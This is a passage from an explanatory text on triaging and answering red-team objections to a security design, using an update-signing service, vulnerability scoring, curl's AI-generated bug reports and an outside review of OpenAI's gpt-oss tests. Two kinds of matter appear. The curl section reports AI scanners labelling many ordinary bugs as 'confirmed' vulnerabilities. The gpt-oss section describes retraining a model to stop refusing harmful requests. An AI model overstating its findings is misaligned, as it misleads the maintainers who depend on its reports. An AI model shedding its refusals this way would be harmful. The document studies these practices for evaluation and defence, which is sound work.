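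| The log loses entries when the disk is full | 60% | $30,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 | 9 |
| The log mixes up time zones when managers travel | 90% | $1,000 | $900 | $2,000 | 0.45 |

The company should first examine the objection that would be fatal if it were right, even though it is probably wrong. The time zone objection, which is almost certainly right, comes last and isn't worth checking. If storing every time in one time zone would cost $500, the company should just do that.

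Reviewers can divide the cost of checking an objection by the loss if it is right. For the predictable key, this gives 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. They then only need to judge whether the objection is more likely than that to be right, so it doesn't matter that nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance.

This rule is easy to abuse, since anyone can move an objection to the top of the list by claiming that the flaw could cause an enormous loss. Reviewers should ask how, specifically, the flaw would lead to that loss, and look for a quick partial check before paying for an expensive one. Reading the chip's certificate for an hour may show whether a laboratory tested its random numbers, and so whether the company needs a $20,000 study.

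### Starting with the top claim

Objections to the top claim or its scope should usually come before objections to details, because the answer may make the details irrelevant. Suppose the reviewers have forty objections to the approval software, each of which takes four hours to check, and one objection that the top claim leaves out the outside firm that maintains the server. They think there is a 25% chance that the last objection will force the company to replace the software, in which case half of the forty will no longer apply. Checking it first adds no work, since they would have to check it eventually, and saves an average of 0.25 × 20 × 4 = 20 hours.

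The main exception is a detailed objection that somebody can settle in five minutes. It need not wait for a long argument about scope.

### How strict a first screen should be

With hundreds of objections, reviewers can't carefully estimate three numbers for each one, so they need a quick first screen. Suppose 10 of 200 objections (5%) are valid, meaning both substantive and true. A screen that keeps 90% of the valid objections and rejects 80% of the 190 invalid ones will pass 47 objections, 9 valid and 38 invalid, and lose one valid objection.

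The screen can be worth using even though only 19% of the objections that pass are valid. Suppose screening takes ten minutes per objection and a full investigation takes four hours. Screening all 200 objections and investigating the 47 that pass takes about 220 hours and finds 9 valid ones. Without a screen, a team could use the same 220 hours to investigate 55 objections chosen at random, and would find about 3 valid ones.

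A stricter screen might keep 70% of the valid objections and reject 90% of the rest. It would pass 7 valid and 19 invalid objections, saving another 21 investigations, or 84 hours, but losing two more valid objections. The stricter screen is better only if missing a valid objection harms the company less than losing 42 hours of work. That is probably true for a typing error in the manual, but certainly not for a flaw that lets one person sign an update.

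The company should therefore set its standard for each objection by how much damage the objection would do if true. It can readily dismiss objections that would do little damage, but it should investigate any that would make the top claim false unless somebody can give a specific reason why the objection is wrong.

The screen also needs adjusting when the quality of the objections changes. If 15% of the 200 were valid, the original screen would pass 61 objections, 27 of them valid, and reject three valid ones instead of one. Rechecking a few rejected objections at random is unlikely to find the valid ones. In the first example, a random sample of 20 from the 153 rejected objections would have only a 13% chance of including the valid one. It makes more sense to have a second person reread the rejected objections that would be fatal to the design if valid.

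### Severity scores and decision trees

Software companies have a similar problem with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a product that an attacker could exploit. Many rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can act over a network, whether a user has to do something first, and how much the attack would compromise data confidentiality. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or higher is "critical", and one from 7.0 to 8.9 is "high".

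FIRST, the organisation that maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), says that a CVSS score measures severity, not risk. The score leaves out the effort of checking and is calculated on the assumption that the vulnerability is real. It can help reviewers estimate a loss, but they need more than the score to decide what to examine first.

Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed replacing the CVSS score with a decision tree. They say that nobody has justified the CVSS formula by theory or experiment. They add that its scores are meant to be accurate only to within half a point, so a vulnerability scored 8.9 has about a 40% chance of belonging in the critical band. In their alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the user answers a few questions, and the answers lead to an action. A company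 that writes a patch uses a different tree from one that installs it, because the two make different decisions.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has its own version, which Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting it? | No evidence; a public demonstration exists; yes |
| How much control would an attacker gain? | Partial; total |
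| Could an attacker automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How much would it harm essential work and the public? | Low; medium; high |

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" and "Track*" mean the organisation can fix the vulnerability on its normal schedule, though "Track*" calls for closer watching. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that "Defer", a label in some other SSVC trees, means "do not act at present" and not "do not act at all".

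A tree makes it easier to see why one problem outranks another, but it leaves many problems tied. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found that SSVC separated the vulnerabilities in its sample much less than numerical scores did. People also have to answer a tree's questions by hand, which *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) notes is hard for an organisation with thousands of vulnerabilities. Spring and colleagues called their trees hypotheses that needed testing.

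Neither system suits a design that exists only on paper. For example, the answer to CISA's question about exploitation will always be "no evidence". But a red team can easily write its own decision tree. For the signing service, the team might ask whether the objection would make the top claim false and, if so, whether one person could carry out the attack with access they already have. It would investigate the objection that day if both answers were yes, within the week if only the first were yes, and at the next revision if the first were no.

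### How inconsistently people assign scores

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four vulnerabilities each. One of the eight questions, called "scope", is whether an attack on one component affects others beyond its security boundary. For each of the five vulnerabilities where the researchers examined scope, about 60% of people gave one answer and 40% the other. One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope would get you "10 coin tosses". Another had picked an answer arbitrarily to force the score down to "low".

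Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference, though people who consulted its documentation while scoring did somewhat better.

The researchers chose questions and vulnerabilities that experts found troublesome, so ordinary scores may be more consistent. But the cases weren't obscure, since they included the three most dangerous types of software weakness on a widely used list for 2022. In an earlier study that Wunder and colleagues cite, which used an older version of CVSS and randomly selected vulnerabilities, 38% of people's ratings fell in a different severity band from the official one.

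Different scoring systems also produce conflicting results. Koscinski and colleagues applied four of them to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had disclosed over four months, and found very little agreement, including on which vulnerabilities should rank highest. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things. EPSS, for example, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. But it predicted exploitation poorly, assigning a probability above 50% in advance to fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities later known to be exploited.

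Other differences arise only because the scales differ. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* compared 113 vulnerabilities under two versions of CVSS and found that the average score for ease of exploitation was 8.26 in version 2, where the maximum is 10, and 2.89 in version 3, where the maximum is 3.9.

Most of Wunder's participants thought CVSS useful despite its faults. A rough score is better than none, but CVSS can't support fine distinctions. A red team should investigate an issue scored 9 before one scored 4, but it has no good reason to put an 8.1 ahead of a 7.8 that would take only an hour to check.

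### AI-written reports to the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with around thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of what happened when AI made it easy to report vulnerabilities. These reports concern finished code rather than a design, but the problem of triage is the same.

From 2019, the project paid a bounty to people who found real vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, it paid over $100,000 for 87 of them, and in a normal year more than 15% of reports were correct. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", plausible text about problems that didn't exist. Other reports were just as bad, but nobody could tell whether an AI had written them.

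Each report occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report in twenty was valid, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability.

Stenberg tried several low-effort ways to screen reports. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them publicly helped a little. He decided against charging a fee, partly because it would keep out some people with real findings. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

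The quality of reports then improved sharply. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16% and that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Stenberg doesn't credit the end of the bounty. When somebody asked what the project had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, which supports his explanation.

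Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), the project was receiving more than one report a day by late May, four to five times the 2024 rate. Valid reports also take longer to deal with, because each needs a patch and a public advisory. In July, the exhausted maintainers stopped accepting reports for a month, except from customers with support contracts.

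Even good tools exaggerated. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 more. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
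| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change recommended in the last row would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but classified issues as vulnerabilities far too readily. The project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with earlier rates.

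Despite these figures, curl has reason to keep reading the scanner's reports, though Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings remain trivial. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the same service to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the team had rejected reports because of their source, it would have missed the most important one. It could recognise the report's importance quickly because, according to Stenberg, the report was excellent and included a complete working demonstration.

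Since October 26, the project has asked people to report problems of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them, and has kept only the more serious ones private. Over 90% of recent reports were not serious enough to be kept private. Stenberg admits that the policy gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws. It also relies on reporters not mistaking a serious problem for a minor one, but he says they almost never understate a problem. While there was a bounty, they tended to call everything critical. A reporter's severity label is therefore a poor guide to what the team should examine first.

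### When weak objections hide a strong one

The red team has to decide which objections to check and how many to pass along. Experiments on persuasion suggest that a long list can be less convincing than a short one.

*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans. People judged a drug's side effects to be less severe overall when an advertisement listed minor side effects along with the serious ones, instead of the serious ones alone. A likely explanation for this "dilution effect" is that people average the items instead of adding them up. If a reader rates one objection 9 out of 10 and four others 2 out of 10, the four weaker objections raise the total from 9 to 17 but lower the average from 9 to 3.4.

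People who write such lists don't seem to expect this. In *The Presenter's Paradox* (2012), Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz asked people to choose a penalty for littering, and 86% preferred a $750 fine plus two hours of community service to the fine alone. But people who were asked to judge a penalty's harshness rated the fine alone as harsher.

A weak argument can do harm even when it is the only one given. In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) found that people given one weak reason to expect an outcome thought it less likely than people given no reason, although other people agreed that the reason supported it. They call this the weak evidence effect, and suggest that people focus on the reason they are given and overlook other reasons to expect the outcome. Similarly, an engineer who reads one weak objection to the signing service might become more confident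 in the service.

None of these experiments involved engineers reviewing a design. Their findings, like those on devil's advocates, probably matter most when nobody can demonstrate an objection or when a busy manager reads only the summary. The red team can guard against these effects with almost no extra work by putting the fatal objection alone on the first page and the minor ones in an appendix.

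### When minor weaknesses combine

The red team shouldn't delete minor objections, because two weaknesses that are harmless separately can be serious together. Suppose the signing server records each approval under the file's name, and a developer can replace an uploaded file without changing its name. The first is harmless if every file has a unique name, and the second is harmless if the server ties each approval to the file's contents, so a reviewer might reasonably rate each "low". Together, they let a developer get one file approved and then replace it with another that the server still treats as approved.

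Together they make the top claim false. Alice, a dishonest manager, uploads a harmless update called "update-12" and Bob approves it. She then replaces it with a malicious file of the same name and adds her own approval. The server finds two approvals for "update-12" and signs a file that Bob has never seen.

The curl vulnerability of September worked in a similar way. The program kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, so a malicious server could fill that memory with its own data. Modern operating systems make this hard to exploit by placing programs at unpredictable addresses. But curl also sent the server information about those addresses, so an attacker could combine the two problems to run code on the victim's computer. Both problems came from one mistake here, but flaws described in two separate reports could be combined in the same way.

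Scoring objections one at a time tends to hide such combinations. Wunder and colleagues asked participants to rate a web server that reveals its software version. This helps an attacker look up known vulnerabilities but does no damage by itself, so its severity under CVSS rules should be "none". Only 9% of participants rated it "none" and most rated it "medium", but neither rating shows what an attacker would need to combine it with.

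Checking every combination is rarely practical, since forty minor weaknesses make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A quicker method is to list what each weakness gives an attacker and what the attacker needs before using it, then look for matches. In the signing example, one weakness gives the attacker a different file under an approved name, and the attacker needs such a file to use the other.

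When the reviewers find a match, they should move the pair to the top of the list and treat it as a single objection with the combined loss. The company can stop this attack by fixing either weakness. If it fixes only the cheaper one, the other should stay on the list, since a later change to the design may create another weakness that can be combined with it.

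## What counts as an answer to an objection

Engineers and reviewers can easily disagree about whether a reply answers an objection. Suppose a reviewer of the signing service writes, "An administrator could lower the number of approvals to one," and an engineer replies, "We've looked at this and we're comfortable with it." The engineer may mean that the objection is false, that the problem has been fixed, or that the company has decided to accept the risk, and customers would feel very differently about these.

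### The possible outcomes

It helps to agree in advance on a short list of outcomes for an objection and on what somebody has to write down before claiming one.

| Outcome | What it means | What to write down | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The objection is false | The argument and evidence against it | A reviewer who did not write the answer |
| Sustained, and the design repaired | The objection was true, and a change has removed the weakness | The flaw, the change, and evidence that the change works | Reviewers who have examined the new design |
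| Sustained, and the claim narrowed | The objection defeats the old claim but not the new one | Both versions of the claim, and who relied on the old one | The design's owner, after telling those people |
| Accepted as a residual risk | The weakness remains | Its likelihood, the possible harm, the reasons for accepting it and who accepted it | Somebody with the authority to delay the release |
| Still open | Nobody has settled the objection | What is missing, and who will look for it | Nobody, because this is the default |

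The last column is advice, not an established rule. People who have built a design usually want it to pass. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that a safety case be challenged first by colleagues who did not help write it, then by outsiders. It compares this to a trial, where a biased defence lawyer does no harm because the prosecutor is biased the other way. But a trial also has a judge, and an engineer who can close objections to their own design is acting as both defence lawyer and judge.

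A mitigation does not automatically close an objection. *Defeater Cards* gives each objection a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. The card about a drone's sensors lists a mitigation but is still marked "open". Some drones can't use that mitigation, and even those that can might miss another aircraft.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, say some remaining risks are acceptable or unavoidable, but insist that people make this judgement consciously and record it in the assurance case. They define risk as likelihood multiplied by consequences, but sometimes nobody can estimate either.

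*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives an invented example. A developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. A reviewer doubts that one day is enough for detection. To accept this doubt as a residual risk, somebody has to estimate how likely a slow detection is and how much damage the attack would do in the meantime. But nobody knows much about a type of attack that does not exist yet, and the paper found no method in Assurance 2.0 for making the estimate. The developer should therefore leave the objection open or weaken its claim.

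### The rules of Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, the method that the DeepMind reviewers used, has exact rules for working out how an objection affects the rest of a case. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. An unsupported claim may well be true, but the case does not currently establish it. The main rules are:

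1. A claim is true if everything it rests on is true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
2. When a reviewer attaches an objection to part of the case, the claim it affects becomes unsupported, even if nobody has investigated the objection. By the previous rule, so does every claim above it, including the top claim.
3. If somebody shows that the objection is true, the claim stays unsupported. The engineers must then change the case, and perhaps the design.
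4. If somebody shows that the objection is false, the case stands as if nobody had raised it.
5. If nobody can show either, the claim stays unsupported.

A false subclaim makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false, because that claim could still be true for a different reason. If it is raining, the street is wet, but a dry sky doesn't prove that the street is dry, because somebody may have washed it. Logicians call the mistake of concluding that it is dry "denying the antecedent". A true objection also usually leaves a claim unsupported, because it may cast doubt on the claim without contradicting it. The exception is an "exact" defeater, which states the direct opposite of the claim, so if the defeater is true, the claim is false.

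These rules give reviewers a lot of power, since a note that reads "I think there is something wrong here" is enough to suspend the top claim. This is tolerable because suspension only means that the case is unfinished, and because somebody can dismiss the doubt after looking into it.

The engineers have a harder task, because a refutation needs its own argument and evidence. Suppose the engineers claim A and a reviewer objects that A is false. If the engineers reply only that the objection is false, they have just repeated A. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this achieves nothing, however often the two sides repeat the exchange.

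### An objection to an objection

The signing service's top claim is that no one acting alone can get an update signed. This rests partly on the subclaim that the server signs a file only after two approvals. Suppose the rest of the case is sound. The two sides might argue about the administrator as follows.

| What happens | The objection is | The subclaim and top claim are |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers finish their case | Not yet raised | True |
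| A reviewer writes, "An administrator could lower the number of approvals to one" | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The engineers reply, "The server always requires two approvals" | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The reviewer finds the setting in the server's manual | True | Unsupported |
| The engineers show that the manual is for an older model | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The engineers show that the new model's hardware rejects any number below two | False | True |

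The engineers' first reply only repeats the subclaim. Their point about the manual is correct and undercuts the reviewer's evidence, but the new model may still have the same setting. Discrediting the evidence against a design isn't enough reason to trust it.

The last reply succeeds because it shows that no administrator can lower the number to one, which directly contradicts the objection. It also adds new evidence, such as the manufacturer's specification and a test on a sample of the hardware.

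Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The argument is that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. Somebody objects that any of the three could soon fail. The defenders reply that the bulb is an LED, which lasts a long time. That covers the bulb but not the switch or the wiring, so the objection survives and the claim that the light works is still unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the case must also cover future failures. In a long document, a reader could easily mistake a partial answer like this for a complete one.

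Somebody can also set aside an objection without showing that it is false. If they designate it as a residual risk and justify this in writing, the rules count it as false, and the claim it attacked can be true again. This is reasonable for a minor risk. But suppose the company accepted the risk that an administrator could lower the number of approvals to one. Its diagram would show "No one person can get an update signed alone" as true, although everyone involved would know that an administrator could. When an accepted risk contradicts the top claim, the company should also narrow the claim.

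The company should also keep its refuted objections, since later reviewers will probably have the same doubts. People disagree about whether the finished case should display them. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar's view that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". Their software lets readers show or hide the objections, which seems a good solution.

### Dung's abstract argumentation

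An older theory takes a different approach to disputes. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to formalise the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". The theory reduces a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It has three central ideas:

- **Attack** is a relation between two arguments. Whoever draws up the list decides that B attacks A.
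- **Defence** is a counterattack. A set of arguments defends A if, for every argument that attacks A, something in the set attacks that attacker.
- **The grounded set** is the smallest set that contains every argument it defends and no others. It is what a cautious person would accept.

If F(S) stands for all the arguments that a set S defends, the grounded set is the smallest S for which F(S) = S. If the number of arguments is finite, anyone can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing. The empty set defends only the arguments that nothing attacks, so those go in first.

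Here are four arguments about the signing service:

- A: No one person can get an update signed alone, because the server requires two managers' keys.
- B: A manager can ask the replacement desk for a key in a colleague's name. (Attacks A.)
- C: The desk phones the colleague before it issues the key. (Attacks B.)
- D: The desk phones whatever number is on the request form. (Attacks C.)

The table shows the set after each round, first without D and then with it.

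| Round | A, B and C only | All four arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty | Empty |
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 | A, C | B, D |
| 3 | A, C | B, D |

Without D, nothing attacks C, so C goes into the set first. C defends A, the company's claim, by attacking B, so A goes in too. When D is included, it goes in first and defends B by attacking C, so B goes in next. A stays out because B attacks it and nothing in the set attacks B.

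Suppose an engineer presents argument E, insisting that the desk takes the number from the company's personnel records. D and E contradict each other, so each attacks the other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the first round adds nothing and the grounded set is empty. Dung illustrates such a standoff with two arguments, that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker and that he was not one because he was a Republican.

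Dung also defines "preferred" sets, which suit a less cautious reasoner. A preferred set contains no internal conflict, defends all its members and cannot grow without losing one of those properties. There are two here, one containing A, C and E for the company and the other containing B and D for the reviewer. The theory gives no basis for choosing between them, but somebody could settle the matter by visiting the desk.

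### Why Assurance 2.0 does not pick a winner

Dung's method accepts C as soon as somebody states it, provided nobody attacks it. In Assurance 2.0, C would be unsupported until the engineers produced evidence that the desk makes the calls. The difference matters for a security design because a reviewer who runs out of time should not lose the argument by default.

Bloomfield and colleagues also have a different aim, which is to find the disputed parts of the case so that somebody can resolve them before the case is finished. They considered nonmonotonic logics, which are systems for drawing conclusions from incomplete or conflicting information. Dung had shown that these are mostly special forms of abstract argumentation. Such a system can conclude that a bird flies, then withdraw that conclusion when told that the bird is a penguin. Bloomfield and colleagues decided that they did not need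 to work out what to believe while a dispute continues. A doctor in an emergency may have to act on conflicting information, but a company can usually delay a release while somebody visits the replacement desk.

Neither method tests whether an argument is good. Dung deliberately ignores the content of the arguments, so if D had been "The desk closes at five" and somebody had listed it as an attack on C, the company's claim would still have failed.

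Assurance 2.0 requires more, but its rules only check that evidence is present, and they treat each step of the reasoning as sound unless somebody attaches an objection to it. If the engineers attach the wrong test report to their refutation, it will count as a refutation until a person reads the report and complains. People also have to decide whether an objection bears on the claim it points to. The rules are therefore good at making sure that nobody forgets an objection, but they can't show that the answer to it was correct. Even the tracking of objections was incomplete in 2024, because the software for Assurance 2.0 did not yet support the rules for refutation.

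### An outside review of OpenAI's tests

A review of an AI model shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has answered its reviewers. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI would not be able to recall the model once it was released, so before the release it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

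*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI's researchers trained copies of the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether this would bring it to "High" capability under OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

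OpenAI asked METR, Daniel Kang and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to review its method before it released the model. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. According to METR, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, aimed to improve testing and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

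METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent.

| METR's urgent request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance, and retested all the models |
| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors |
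| Show how results in biology and cybersecurity improve with more computation | Published this for one test, by METR's account |
| State what resources a less well-equipped attacker would have | Described an attacker with expertise, data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars |
| Separate refusals from a lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for High capability, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

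METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. It was generous about the computation results, since it had asked for them in both fields. OpenAI writes in the model card that it added plots for both. The description of the attacker also doesn't quite match, because few people would call a budget of millions of dollars modest. But if an attacker with that budget can't bring the model to High capability, a poorer one using the same methods presumably can't either.

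### How many recommendations did OpenAI adopt?

METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented.

OpenAI reports 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. That leaves ten non-urgent recommendations, but by METR's count, it alone made 11. OpenAI may have merged similar requests or labelled their urgency differently. A public list giving each recommendation's number, author and outcome would have prevented the confusion.

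### The recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI gave METR its reasons for each recommendation it did not adopt. In the model card, OpenAI gives reasons only for refusing the three urgent requests it turned down, and it doesn't name the reviewers who made them. None of the three is among the six recommendations that METR lists as urgent.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this work elsewhere and expected little from repeating all the tests. Wallace and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that taking the most popular of many answers did not improve the score on one biology test, and that adding software around the model helped little in brief cybersecurity trials. For the tests it didn't rerun, OpenAI judged that the likely gain was too small to justify the work. That may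 be right, but under the rules of Assurance 2.0 this reply accepts a residual risk rather than refuting the objection.

Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledged the test's limitations but answered that removing it would leave a major gap, because no other test provided the same information, and that broader changes to its criteria were beyond the scope of the release. This is a good reply, since dropping an imperfect test would not improve the coverage. OpenAI also responded to the underlying weakness by building a new test from 52 procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories.

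The reviewer's remaining request was for OpenAI to calculate how well attackers would perform if they used an open model for whatever a closed model refuses to do. OpenAI answered that closed models had not refused its harmless substitute tasks, with one exception, so the calculation would reveal little about malicious ones. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that gpt-oss refused substantially on only one of their biology tests. OpenAI's answer is a strong argument against the proposed calculation, but it leaves open how much an attacker could gain by combining models.

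### The request for clear thresholds

METR's request for clear criteria mattered because a single test could decide the classification. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Someone who considered ProtocolQA essential could place o3 below High, but others might disagree.

OpenAI answered the part of the objection about ProtocolQA by explaining that the test measured an ability to detect errors that the other tests missed. On the criteria, it said it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

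METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. This time OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, which it called "internal pre-registered thresholds". It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them.

There is a reasonable case for a holistic process. Each test is only a proxy for what a model could do in the world, and a model might pass or fail one for reasons that have little to do with danger. OpenAI had already stated in its framework that test results inform the decision but don't determine it. It also published experts' scores for comparison and named one explicit marker, a score of 36.4% on its new laboratory test, which is what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. Every model scored lower than that.

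But the result can depend on which expert score the models are compared with. On a test of practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A reader of the model card can't tell which score a model would have to beat for the result to count towards High capability.

The claim under review was that gpt-oss-120b stays below High even after hostile retraining. METR's concern is an undercutting defeater, since the scores may be accurate but nobody can conclude that they are below High without knowing where High begins. The reply about a holistic process explains how OpenAI makes the decision, but not where High begins. The reply about internal thresholds could refute the objection if the thresholds are sensible and the scores fall below them. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word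 for this, so for them the claim remains unsupported. OpenAI's staff can check the thresholds and may reasonably consider the objection closed. METR's verdict of "partially addressed" is therefore fair.

OpenAI has an argument that does not need a published threshold. The retrained model scored lower than o3 on all but one of the main biology tests, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and if that judgement was correct, gpt-oss-120b is probably below High too. This is useful evidence, but outsiders still have to ask how OpenAI classified o3.

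OpenAI decided which recommendations to adopt, and its own advisory group decided whether the model was too capable. METR's main recourse was to publish its disagreement, but a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. The reference was part of METR's discussion of the thresholds, so readers can't see how the paper changed on the point METR considered unresolved.

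METR would prefer OpenAI to publish its thresholds, but suggested as a compromise that the company could instead show them to outside reviewers before each round of tests. The reviewers could then check whether the thresholds made sense and whether the scores fell below them.

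## When a design can be repaired and when it cannot

When reviewers uphold an objection, the engineers usually propose a repair, and somebody has to judge whether it can work. A company that misjudges this may spend months patching a design that could never meet its requirements, or abandon one that only needed a different chip.

### Judging a proposed repair

An objection to one component is usually the easiest to answer. If the chip in the signing service produces predictable random numbers, the company can replace the chip and keep the rest of the design. An objection to the principle of the design is harder to answer. The signing service relies on a second, honest manager to stop a malicious update, but an attacker who tampers with the build tools can defeat that safeguard however good the chips and keys are. The company would then need a different kind of safeguard, such as two separately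 maintained machines that build the same update and compare the results. To tell the two kinds of objection apart, reviewers can ask whether the objection would still hold if every component worked perfectly.

A repair may also stop one attack but leave similar ones possible. A phone call from the replacement desk makes it harder to collect a key in a colleague's name, but one person can still link a key to a name when the company hires a manager. To prevent all attacks of this kind, the engineers could make the server refuse any new link until two other managers confirm it. Reviewers can check how much a repair covers by changing the original attack as little as possible and trying it again.

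The repair is a new design that nobody has reviewed. Suppose a fire destroys nine of the ten managers' keys. The company no longer has the two managers it needs to confirm replacements, so it can't sign anything, and the engineers will be tempted to add an emergency override that one person can use. Repairs that only their authors had tested have often failed when outsiders who knew about the repair tested them. The reviewers therefore need to see the new design, not just a note that the problem is fixed.

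Some repairs fix a weakness but defeat the purpose of the design. If all ten managers had to approve every update, a single honest manager could stop any conspiracy. But if each manager is independently available on 90% of days, all ten are available on only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of days. Customers would wait longer for urgent security fixes, which are one of the main reasons for having updates.

Occasionally somebody can prove that no repair exists. Suppose the company has two requirements:

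1. No one person can get an update signed alone.
2. The manager on night duty can get an urgent update signed without reaching anybody else.

Any design that meets the second requirement lets the night manager get an update signed alone, so it breaks the first. No chip, key or procedure can avoid this, so the engineers can stop looking for a design that meets both. The proof applies only to the requirements as stated, though. The company could pay a second manager to be on call, or limit the night manager to returning customers to an older version that two managers have already approved.

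Such proofs are rare. Much more often, reviewers know only that every repair so far has failed. This is evidence that a repair is impossible, and it is stronger if people with different ideas made the attempts, but it is not proof. The slow progress against adversarial examples that Sinha and colleagues described is evidence of this kind. In the short run, the company should avoid depending on a repair it does not have, whether or not one has been proved impossible. In the longer run, a proof means that the company should change its requirements, whereas repeated failures may only mean that it should keep looking.

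### Proposing and breaking: eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has turned the search for repairs into a game with rules. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies this game to an unsolved problem about AI systems that have information they do not report.

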